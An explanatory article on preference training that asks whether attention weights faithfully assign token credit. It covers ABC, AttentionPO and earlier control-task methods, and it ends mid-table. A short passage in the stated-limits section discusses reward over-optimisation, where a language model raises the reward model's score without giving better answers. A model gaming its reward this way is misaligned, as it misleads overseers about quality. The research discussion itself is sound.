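# Are attention weights faithful enough to assign credit in preference training?

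## How preference training scores a response and what faithful credit means

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the responses that people prefer. It usually comes after pre-training on a large body of text and fine-tuning on examples of good answers. A person, or an AI model standing in for one, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give any response a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

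The score applies to the whole response, but training changes the probability of each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training method therefore has to divide the score, or the training update, among the tokens, and each token's share is its credit. Some methods set these shares using attention weights, which the reward model already computes as it processes the response. The dispute is over whether those weights reflect what produced the score.

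### A score learned from comparisons

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which still dominates current practice according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

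$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score gap of 0 means either response is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is logistic regression on score differences.

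Only the differences between scores carry meaning. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that adding the same constant to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged. This makes it awkward to divide a score among tokens, because the score's zero point is a convention. Add 10 to every score and the reward model's judgements stay the same, but each token's portion grows. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) mention in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers often shift the scores to average zero, but that zero point is still a convention.

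A reward model is normally built from a language model, which turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector through many layers. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with a small linear layer that converts one vector into one number. In the default design that Lambert describes, that vector is the one at the last token, often a marker for the end of the response. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear layer on top of its last hidden layer.

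Suppose a prompt asks for a one-sentence film review, and the people who made the comparisons preferred warm reviews to cold ones. The language model writes "The acting is superb but the plot is dull," and the reward model gives it a score of 0.4. (This review and all its numbers are invented.) A reader can see that "superb" helped and "dull" hurt, but the score doesn't show either effect.

One remedy is to collect finer judgements. Process reward models score each step of a piece of reasoning, but a person or an automatic procedure has to label the steps. The methods in dispute here try to get finer credit from the ordinary reward model instead.

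### From one score to an update for every token

Reinforcement learning treats writing as a sequence of actions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token, which is added to the old state to form the new one. The language model is the policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which gives a probability to every possible next token. In this setting, the reward model gives zero at every step until the response ends, and then gives the full score (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This is a sparse reward. A dense reward arrives at every token, or at many of them. Reward redistribution turns a sparse reward into a dense one by splitting the score across tokens into parts that add up to it.

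The return is the sum of all rewards in one response. The reward-to-go is the sum from a given token to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Reinforcement learning in other fields often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. RLHF almost always sets $\gamma = 1$. Lambert explains that the score applies to the completed response, so there is no principled reason to count early tokens for less. With a sparse reward, this makes the reward-to-go the same at every token, so it is 0.4 at both "The" and "dull".

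The basic training step, the policy gradient, moves the model's parameters along

$$\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\Psi_t$ is a number expressing how good the token was. A positive $\Psi_t$ makes the token likelier in that context and a negative one makes it less likely. The crudest choice is to use the return for every token, so that a good review reinforces all its words, the bad ones included. This is less foolish than it sounds. Over many samples "dull" will turn up more often in low-scoring reviews than in high-scoring ones, the mistakes cancel, and the average update points the right way. The cost is noise. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that the variance of the update grows with the number of actions that share one score, and a typical RLHF response runs to about 500 tokens.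 So a sparse reward makes learning slow and unstable, but it does not aim learning at the wrong target. Any cleverer way of dividing the score has to improve on that.

The standard way to cut the noise is to compare what happened with what was to be expected. A value function $V(s_t)$ is the expected reward-to-go from a given state. The advantage of a token is how much better things look after it than before:

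$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that made RLHF popular, trains a separate network to estimate $V$ at every token and uses the resulting advantages in the update. To keep any single update from going too far, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar\rho_t A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response, and $\bar\rho_t$ is the same ratio held within a narrow band around 1, for instance between 0.8 and 1.2. Once the ratio has moved past the limit in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update.

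PPO for language models also subtracts a penalty from the reward at each token, $\beta\,(\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t))$, which grows as the model drifts from the reference model, a frozen copy of itself. The difference in log probabilities averages to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty technically makes the reward dense, but Chan and colleagues observe that it contains no information about how to raise the reward model's score.

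In practice PPO rarely uses the one-step advantage above, because an error in the estimated values feeds straight into it. Generalized advantage estimation blends short and long looks ahead:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ relies entirely on the value network, and $\lambda = 1$ uses the full observed return; 0.95 is a common default. PPO therefore already gives different tokens different credit, using a learned forecast of the final score. Researchers still debate how good that forecast is over thousands of tokens.

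Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does away with the forecast. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each, and measures each score against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the same $A_i$. If the group of film reviews averages 0.1, the review that scored 0.4 is above average, so the update raises the probabilities of "superb", "but" and "dull" alike. GRPO is best known for training mathematical reasoning, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes using it to bring a general model closer to human preferences.

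Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy which best trades reward against the KL penalty determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the language model can learn from the comparisons directly. Let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of response $y$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. With $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, the loss is

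$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Minimising the loss makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The update is stronger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The credit problem remains in another form. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the loss weights every token equally, whether or not it had anything to do with the preference.

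### How the last token gathers the response

Since the score comes from the vector at the last token, anything that "superb" contributes must reach that vector. Attention is the operation that carries it there. At each attention step the model multiplies every token's current vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query of token $t$ and the key of token $i$ combine into one number, their dot product, which measures how well they match. The softmax function then converts these numbers into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's new vector is the weighted sum of the values:

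$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z'_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention weight, the share that token $t$ takes from token $i$. In a left-to-right model, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the complete response.

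Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A model stacks many layers, with further processing between them. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore has 1,024 separate attention weights from the last token to "dull". Giving a single figure for the attention on a word requires choosing which weight to use or how to average them.

A token's attention weight can also differ from its influence on the score. Position $i$ contributes $\alpha_{t,i} v_i$ to the last token, so a large weight adds little if the value vector is small or if the scoring layer is insensitive to it. By the later layers, the vector at the position of "dull" also contains information from "superb" and everything else before it, so a weight on that position is not quite a weight on the word. Chan and colleagues nevertheless treat the attention map as an attribution,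 a method that gives each input token a number for its effect on the output, reasoning that it shows which tokens the model attends to when it predicts the reward.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attribution can be wrong without any reader noticing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

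A heat-map of the film review that highlights "superb" and "dull" is plausible, because a person would have picked those words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Plausibility and faithfulness may still go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them for explanations that models write in words, though in a small sample.

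Jacovi and Goldberg argue that attention's one-time reputation for being inherently interpretable is only a claim until someone tests it. A common test is erasure, which removes the tokens that the explanation ranks highest to check that the output changes, or the lowest to check that it does not. Heat-maps and erasure both assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. This assumption often fails in language, as in "not dull", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

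Their other argument is that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it departs from what the model did. A verdict of "unfaithful" is therefore nearly guaranteed and not very informative. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. In preference training, the purpose is to train a better language model, and a rough guide to the important tokens might be enough.

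### Three questions about one review

Zhang warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified quantity called "credit". People arguing about attention often treat three questions as one: which tokens the reward model attended to, which tokens changed the score, and which tokens training should adjust. For the film review, each question can have a different answer.

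| Token | Attention weight from the last token | Effect on the score, rest of the text fixed | Change in expected score on writing the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.15 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| but | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| dull | 0.35 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| full stop | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The attention weights show where the model attended (the missing 0.20 is on the other words). "Dull" has the largest weight, and the full stop has a larger weight than "superb". Attention weights are never negative, so the 0.35 on "dull" doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the score.

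Finding out which tokens affected the score requires changing them. Replacing "superb" alone with "adequate" lowers the score from 0.4 to −0.8, while replacing "dull" alone with "adequate" raises it to 1.8. The measured effect depends on the substitute, so Zhang includes the choice of comparison in the definition of a causal effect. It also depends on whether the reward model scores the edited text sensibly. Lambert reports that responses cut off partway can receive unpredictable scores, and the same may be true of sentences with missing words.

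Which tokens training should adjust depends on the language model as much as the reward model. Suppose the language model nearly always complains about something after writing "superb but". The response's expected score was 1.2 before "but" and 0.5 after it, so most of the drop came before "dull". If the language model had not written "dull", it would probably have written "tedious" and scored about the same. Most of the negative advantage is therefore at "but", even though that word got almost no attention and changing it to "and" would hardly affect the score. A perfectly faithful account of the reward model's judgement would identify "superb" and "dull" and miss "but".

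There are three main positions on how to split the score. Chan and colleagues' method, Attention Based Credit, uses the attention weights, which take almost no extra computation to obtain and which Chan and colleagues believe mark the tokens that matter. Others would measure each token's effect on the reward, for example by its Shapley value, which is the token's average contribution across many combinations of the other tokens. The third position is that the split need not be faithful as long as training on it improves the language model.

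## The case for spreading the reward by the reward model's attention

A reward model computes many intermediate values on the way to its score, and ordinary RLHF uses none of them. Chan and colleagues, who presented Attention Based Credit (ABC) at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, consider this a waste. In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from an external source, such as a game or a physical task, that the learner can't look inside, but in preference training it comes from a neural network that the developers can inspect. ABC therefore gives more of the reward to the tokens that the reward model attended to most.

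Most earlier methods of reward redistribution train an extra model to calculate the shares. ABC doesn't need one, because the reward model has mostly computed the attention weights by the time it outputs a score.

### From attention weights to token rewards

The language model first writes a complete response, and the reward model scores it. ABC then takes the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, as seen from the last token. It averages them over the layer's heads, which gives one number for each token in the prompt and the response. The prompt's tokens drop out, since the language model didn't write them, and ABC rescales the remaining numbers so that they sum to 1. Call the result for token $t$ its share, $\alpha_t$. If $R$ is the score and $T$ the last token, the rewards are

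$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R \ \ \text{for } t < T, \qquad r_T = \beta\,\alpha_T R + (1-\beta)R$$

The setting $\beta$, between 0 and 1, mixes the attention-based rewards with the usual reward at the end. The reward is sparse at $\beta = 0$ and distributed entirely by attention at $\beta = 1$. The attention shares sum to 1, so the rewards add up to $R$ for any $\beta$. PPO then runs as usual, with the KL penalty.

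Suppose the response is "What a superb film", the score is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.8 (the numbers are again invented). Attention then distributes 2.4 of the 3 points among the tokens, and the last token receives the other 0.6 on top of its share.

| Token | Share of attention | Reward under ABC | Reward-to-go under ABC | Reward-to-go, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.1 | 0.24 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
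| a | 0.2 | 0.48 | 2.76 | 3.00 |
| superb | 0.6 | 1.44 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84 | 0.84 | 3.00 |

"Superb" gets the largest reward, but its reward-to-go is lower than that of "What" because reward-to-go also counts the rewards of all later tokens. "Superb" gets its extra credit through the advantage. Early in training, the value network has learned little, and if its forecasts are all about zero, a token's one-step advantage is its own reward, which is 1.44 for "superb" and 0.24 for "What". With a sparse reward, the one-step advantage would then be zero for every token except "film".

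Two choices in this recipe are conventions. Chan and colleagues use the last layer because they consider it the most relevant to the prediction, and they average over heads, though they allow that particular heads or layers might specialise. They don't report trying other layers. The rescaling also hides how much attention the response received. If the last token gave 90% of its attention to the prompt and 10% to the response, the response's tokens would still divide the whole score, in proportions set by that 10%.

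They also offer a proof that splitting the reward this way leaves the best policy unchanged, so they expected ABC to help more with the speed and stability of training than with the quality of the finished model.

### Three tasks and two baselines

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with the sparse reward and with a uniform split, which divides the score equally among the response's tokens. Within each task they kept the PPO settings, the KL target and the total reward per response the same, so the methods differed only in how they distributed the reward along the response. The uniform split is the important comparison because it gives a dense reward, as ABC does, but contains no information about which tokens mattered.

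In the first task, GPT-2, a small language model, learned to write positive film reviews. A second copy of GPT-2, trained to classify IMDb reviews as positive or negative, scored each review. The score was the classifier's raw output for "positive" minus its raw output for "negative".

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries. The third was single-turn dialogue, which the researchers call a proof of concept. A 3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on helpfulness comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, scored the responses of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Everything had to fit on one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, so for the larger models the researchers stored the original weights at 4-bit precision and trained only small added matrices.

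| Task | ABC | Sparse reward | Uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

These are average scores over training, with 95% confidence intervals. A method can have a higher average because it learns sooner or because it reaches a higher final score, and the averages don't distinguish between the two.

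Attention did best on the film reviews. ABC needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the sparse reward's highest level, and it seems to have levelled off higher. Splitting the reward uniformly did worse than leaving it all at the end, so a dense reward didn't help by itself and the attention weights must have added something. However, the attention came from a sentiment classifier trained on labels, not on comparisons between two responses. Judging whether a review is positive is also a much narrower task than judging whether an answer is helpful, and it may depend on only a few strongly worded phrases.

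On summaries the intervals overlap, and the experiment shows no clear difference between the three methods.

In dialogue, the task closest to how developers use RLHF, ABC beat the sparse reward by 0.77 points. The uniform split beat it by 0.66 points, or 86% of that gain, so most of the benefit came from having a reward at every token. Dividing the reward by attention added only 0.11 points, and the two intervals barely avoid overlapping, with ABC's starting at 6.51 and the uniform split's ending at 6.50.

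All of these numbers are the scoring model's scores, which only approximate what people want. To check the quality of the dialogue more directly, Chan and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model chooses between two responses to the same instruction. Its results correlate with human judgements at 0.93. ABC's response beat the sparse-reward model's 69.32% of the time (± 1.62 points). That is a large margin, but the comparison did not include the uniform split, which earned nearly the same reward as ABC and might have won by nearly as much.

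They also varied $\beta$ between 0 and 1 on the film reviews, with ten runs at each setting. The average reward rose steadily as attention distributed more of the reward, and every setting above 0.1 did significantly better than the sparse reward. The best setting may have been $\beta = 1$, which leaves no separate reward at the end. The sweep didn't include a mix of the end reward with uniform shares, but the purely uniform split did poorly on this task, which suggests that such a mix would not have done as well.

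Chan's team plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model and found that the model trained with ABC got a higher reward than the one trained with the sparse reward at almost every distance. The sparse-reward model tended to overshoot, moving far from the reference model and then coming part of the way back.

### Why a dense reward helps at all

In the film-review task, Chan and colleagues constrained the reviews to four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. As the reviews grew longer, training on the sparse reward became unstable, often reaching a good policy and then losing it. The runs that didn't fail did about as well as those on short reviews, so the average fell mainly because more runs failed. ABC and the uniform split stayed stable at every length, and all the dense methods got higher rewards on long reviews than on short ones. Chan's team didn't search widely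 for better PPO settings, and they acknowledge that other settings might have made training on the sparse reward stable.

The formula for generalized advantage estimation suggests why response length matters. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the value network has not yet learned to predict anything. A reward at the end reaches a token 25 places earlier at $0.95^{25}$, or 28%, of its strength, and a token 150 places earlier at about 0.05%. Until the predictions improve, the start of a long response gets almost no signal from a sparse reward. Any split that gives some of the reward earlier shortens the distance, even if it rewards the wrong tokens.

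In the dialogue task, ABC greatly reduced the value network's error, which PPO tracks as its value loss. Chan's team suggest this as one reason for the better responses. Dense rewards give the value network less noisy returns to learn from, so it converges faster and the policy gets more accurate advantages. Part of the reduction probably comes from having smaller values to predict. In the example above, the network must predict 3 right up to "film" under the sparse reward, while under ABC only 0.84 remains by then. The team's explanation depends on when the reward arrives, so it would apply nearly as well to the uniform split.

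### Attention from the language model instead

A stricter test of the reward model's attention is to replace it with another model's. Chan and colleagues did this on the film reviews, using the attention of the language model that wrote them. One version averaged the language model's attention while it wrote the whole review, and another used its attention while it predicted the final token. They expected both to do worse than ABC, because the language model's attention has no direct connection to the score. They thought it might still help a little by favouring content words over prepositions and filler.

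That is roughly what happened. Both versions varied less between runs than the sparse reward and reached about the same average reward. They looked slightly better than the uniform split, though the curves overlap a lot. ABC did clearly better than either version, so the reward model's attention helps training in some way that the generating model's attention does not.

It is less clear what that property is. The reward model's weights might mark the words that decided the score, or they might follow a simpler pattern that happens to suit PPO, such as favouring the end of the review or particular punctuation marks. The paper does not include a run that shuffles the same weights among the tokens of each response. Such a run would have helped to separate these explanations, because shuffling keeps the sizes of the shares but removes their connection to particular words.

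Later work has had more success with the language model's own attention, in a different setting. *AttnSR* (2026) trains agents on tasks with many steps, where each step is a message from the model and a reply from its surroundings. It estimates how relevant each step was by following the attention backwards from the last step, from each step to the earlier ones it drew on. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, ordinary PPO succeeded in 91.2% of cases and the attention-based version in 97.1%, cutting failures from 24 to 8 out of 274. A control that ignored attention and gave later steps larger rewards reached 92.3%.

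That control is a better test than a uniform split of whether attention does more than make the rewards denser. But the comparison is not clean, because the control also dropped a rule that shrinks the rewards when the attention looks unreliable, and each method had only one training run. In a simulated online shop, where tasks took fewer steps, the method made no detectable difference. *AttnSR* explicitly treats attention as a heuristic sign of relevance, not as evidence that a step caused the outcome.

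Researchers have not agreed on which layers to use. ABC takes the last one, and *AttnSR* combines six from layer 8 to layer 18. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) averages attention over the middle third of the language model's layers to decide which tokens should get a stronger update when training on mathematics problems with GRPO. It also needs an additional pass through the model to obtain the attention maps. Obtaining the weights takes more extra computation than it used to, because much current software computes the output of attention without storing the full set of weights.

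### Stated limits

The first limit, a practical one, is that the reward model and the language model must split text into the same tokens. If the reward model reads "superb" as one token and the language model writes it as two, ABC has one share of the reward for the word and no rule for dividing it between the two tokens. An ordinary sparse reward doesn't have this problem because its score applies to the whole text, however it is split. Developers who build both models can plan for this requirement, but it rules out many published reward models.

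Chan and colleagues also accept that attention can't tell good words from bad ones. Every share of attention is positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. The film review with the superb acting and the dull plot scored 0.4, with 0.15 of the attention on "superb" and 0.35 on "dull". With $\beta = 1$, ABC gives "superb" a reward of 0.06 and "dull" 0.14. "Dull" gets the largest reward even though it lowered the score most, and the full stop gets 0.10, which is also more than "superb" gets.

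They reply that a response with both good and bad parts will have a score near zero, so the misplaced rewards will be small. This depends on where zero is. For the sentiment classifier, zero is the point at which "positive" and "negative" are equally likely, but for a reward model trained on comparisons it is only a convention. If we subtract 1 from all the reward model's scores, the film review gets −0.6, "dull" −0.21 and "superb" −0.09. Both words were rewarded before and are now punished, although the attention weights are the same. The settings listed for all three tasks leave the scores unnormalised, so the zero point was an arbitrary result of the reward model's training.

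The value network can offset some of this, because it learns what reward to expect and PPO acts on the difference between the actual and expected reward. As a more direct remedy, Chan's team suggest replacing attention with an attribution method that gives negative as well as positive values, such as DeepLIFT. This method compares the model's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. Using it would take much more computation, particularly with a large reward model, and so would sacrifice ABC's main advantage.

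Their remaining worry is over-optimisation, in which the language model learns to score higher on the reward model without giving better answers. A method that raises the score more efficiently could make this worse. They saw no sign that ABC over-optimised more than the sparse reward did, but they say they have not explored the question fully.

Chan's team did not test whether the attention weights are faithful, either by removing or replacing heavily weighted words to see whether the score moved or by comparing the weights with any other attribution. Their case for the weights rests on the training results and the argument that attention shows what the model focused on. *SCAR* (2025), which proposes using Shapley values instead, calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance. The film-review results suggest that attention is a useful proxy on that task, but it can be useful in training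 without identifying the words that moved the score.

### Attention as credit in control tasks

The idea of reading credit from attention is older than ABC and comes from research on games and simulated robots. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to divide an episode's total reward among its time steps. Dividing the reward this way helped simulated robots learn to move with less practice, and the paper suggests that attention might also reveal the key moments in an episode.

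In 2020, Ferret, Marinier and colleagues checked one early method against known causes in *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SECRET, trains a separate model to predict whether each reward in a recorded episode is positive, negative or zero. When the model predicts a reward correctly, SECRET credits earlier steps in proportion to the attention they received. The team built a grid world in which an agent earns a reward only after stepping on every switch, so they knew exactly which steps had made the reward possible. They counted a step as credited if its attention weight was above 0.2. On average, 96% of the credited steps had activated a switch, and SECRET found 94% of all the steps that did. Agents trained with this credit also learned faster, including in larger grids and in grids with reversed controls.

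This is better evidence for attention than anything in the ABC experiments, but the model was far simpler than a reward model, with one attention layer and one head. Each step's vector held information from only that step when attention was applied, so a weight on a position was a weight on that step. Ferret and colleagues also hid most of the grid from the model so that it would have to get the information it needed from earlier steps. A reward model built from a language model has many layers, and by the last one each position's vector already contains information from other positions. Nothing in its training pushes it to attend to the causes.

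*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses attention in the model that predicts which of two clips of behaviour a person will prefer. The model gives each step a reward and an attention weight, then predicts the preference from each clip's weighted sum of rewards. The weights are therefore a direct part of the prediction, unlike those ABC takes from an ordinary reward model. On maze tasks with real human preferences, agents trained on the learned rewards averaged 49.4, against 20.2 with a model that judges each step separately and weights all steps equally. Agents trained on the true task reward averaged 58.8. However, *Preference Transformer* used the attention weights only to fit the preferences, and trained its agents on the step rewards alone.

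*Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) takes attention weights from a model that isn't trained on preferences. Its method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a world model to predict what will happen next from what has happened so far, and uses the attention weights to identify which moments best predicted the rest. The reward model then learns from comparisons as usual, with an added penalty when its step rewards differ from its predicted total multiplied by those weights. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method reached 66% of the success rate of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 53% to 56% for four earlier methods. It also did better than splitting the reward uniformly, which performed about as well as the method Hindsight PRIOR extends. When the attention penalty was large enough to outweigh the comparisons, the agent learned nothing.

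Hindsight PRIOR is based on the assumption that people judging a clip attend to the moments that best sum it up, and that a world model attends to similar moments. Verma and Metcalf name this assumption as their main limitation. Their experiments could not have confirmed it, because a program judged the clips instead of people. The program compared clips by adding up a hand-written reward, counting every moment at its exact value, with some deliberate errors in one set of tests. The attention weights still improved learning, although there was no human attention for them to match.

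## Attention as token weights in direct preference optimization

DPO trains on fixed pairs of responses, and its loss counts every token equally. It has no separate reward model to take attention weights from and no reward to divide among tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttentionPO, which prompts the language model itself to judge which response is better, then uses its attention during that judgment to make some tokens count more than others in the loss.

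They name ABC as an inspiration but claim less for attention than Chan's team did. They consider it unsettled whether attention explains a model's output, and they say their method does not assume that it does. They hypothesize that tokens that get more attention when a model compares two responses are more important. This still requires attention to be related to quality, even if it does not fully explain the verdict.

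### Weights from a one-token verdict

Before training starts, the reference model reads a prompt that contains the question and both responses, marked A and B, and answers with one letter. The prompt doesn't reveal which response won the original comparison. AttentionPO records the attention from the verdict to each token of the two responses in the last layer, averaged over the heads as in ABC. It then repeats the comparison with the responses swapped and averages each token's two weights, in case the model favours one position. This takes two extra passes through the model per pair.

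The verdict also attends to the question and the instructions, so AttentionPO rescales the weights to sum to 1 within each response. It then corrects the weight of the first token. Language models tend to give the first tokens a lot of attention whatever those tokens are, a pattern called an attention sink. In the two main models that Huang and colleagues tested, the first token of a response received 12.55% and 8.25% of the weight, nearly four times as much as the second. They inspected the data and found that responses usually open with stock phrases of little importance. In any response of at least five tokens, AttentionPO therefore resets the first token's weight to the average, $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and rescales the rest.

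Here are the steps for an invented five-token response:

| Token | Attention from the verdict | Rescaled to sum to 1 | First token reset | Weight in the loss (× 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| a | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| truly | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| superb | 0.012 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| film | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

In ordinary DPO every number in the last column would be 1.

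### What the weights do to the loss

The quantity $h(y)$ in the DPO loss is a sum with one term for each token. Call token $t$'s term $h_t$, the log of the ratio between its probabilities under the model in training and the reference model. Token-weighted DPO replaces the plain sum with

$$h_a(y) = |y| \sum_t a_t\, h_t$$

where $a_t$ is the token's weight. The rest of the loss stays the same:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_a(y_w) - h_a(y_l)\,]\big)$$

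The weights can come from any source. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang et al., 2025) shows that several earlier variants of DPO amount to different choices of weights. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), for example, gives each token a weight of $1/|y|$ so that long responses don't count for more than short ones. *PORT* (2026) estimates token weights from the model's raw output scores.

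In the training step, each token's gradient is multiplied by its weight. The comparison between responses still determines the direction, so the loss pushes up every token in the preferred response and pushes down every token in the other. Suppose the review with the superb acting and the dull plot was the preferred response, and "superb" received 0.15 of the verdict's attention and "dull" received 0.35. Because the review has ten tokens, their weights would be 1.5 and 3.5, and training would reinforce "dull" most. As in ABC, attention can't mark a bad word in a good response. AttentionPO does avoid ABC's problem with the arbitrary zero point, because DPO uses only the difference between two responses.

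ABC computes new attention weights for every response the language model writes during training. AttentionPO computes its weights once, on a fixed dataset, so the model in training can't change them by writing differently. If Chan's team are right that ABC leaves the best policy unchanged, dividing the reward badly among tokens should mainly slow training. AttentionPO changes the objective, so bad weights could lead to a different final model.

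### The derivation and its gap

Huang and colleagues follow the steps by which Rafailov's team derived DPO, but weight each token in the KL penalty. They look for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, h_a(y) \,\big]$$

where $h_a$ now compares $\pi$ with the reference model. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\, h_a(y)$ plus a term that cancels between the two responses, as in DPO, which leaves the weighted loss. The weights enter through the penalty, but they end up in the implied reward as well, because the derivation obtains the reward from the penalty.

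The weighting also lets the model change unimportant tokens freely and penalises changes to important ones more heavily. This seems backwards, but Huang and colleagues argue that important tokens also dominate the implied reward, so the model has the strongest incentive to over-optimise them, and a stricter penalty on those tokens keeps the reward and penalty in balance.

The derivation is not exact. With unequal weights the penalty is no longer a true KL divergence, and the formula gives only what the paper calls a near-optimal policy. The paper proves a bound on the distance between this policy and the true optimum, and the bound grows with the square root of the largest departure of any token's weight from 1. In one of the training sets, the heaviest token in a response had an average share of about 0.12, and responses averaged roughly 250 tokens, so that token counted about 30 times as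 much as in DPO. With weights this far from 1, the bound is far above the largest possible distance, which is 1, unless training barely changes the model. It therefore guarantees nothing useful about the models in the experiments.

Another gap is that the derivation needs one reward for each response, but the verdict's attention depends on both responses in the pair. The same text could therefore get different weights when paired with a different response. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), which uses gradients to weight the tokens of the rejected response, makes a more modest claim about its own loss. It calls the loss a surrogate for the original objective and explains it by its effect on the gradient. AttentionPO is probably better understood that way too.

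### Results on three benchmarks

Huang and colleagues took their main models and data from the SimPO experiments. Both models are 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. One, called "basic" here, had only learned from example conversations, and the other was Meta's Instruct version. For the basic model, GPT-4 had graded four responses to each prompt, and the best was paired with one of the other three at random. The Instruct model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The Instruct model's preferences therefore still came from a reward model, although AttentionPO doesn't need one to set its weights.

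GPT-4o-mini judged the finished models on three benchmarks. The AlpacaEval score is how often the judge preferred their answers to a GPT-4 Turbo model's, adjusted for length. For MT-Bench, the judge rated answers from 1 to 10. For Arena-Hard, it compared their answers to 500 difficult technical questions with those of an older GPT-4.

| Training | Basic: AlpacaEval | Basic: MT-Bench | Basic: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval | Instruct: MT-Bench | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
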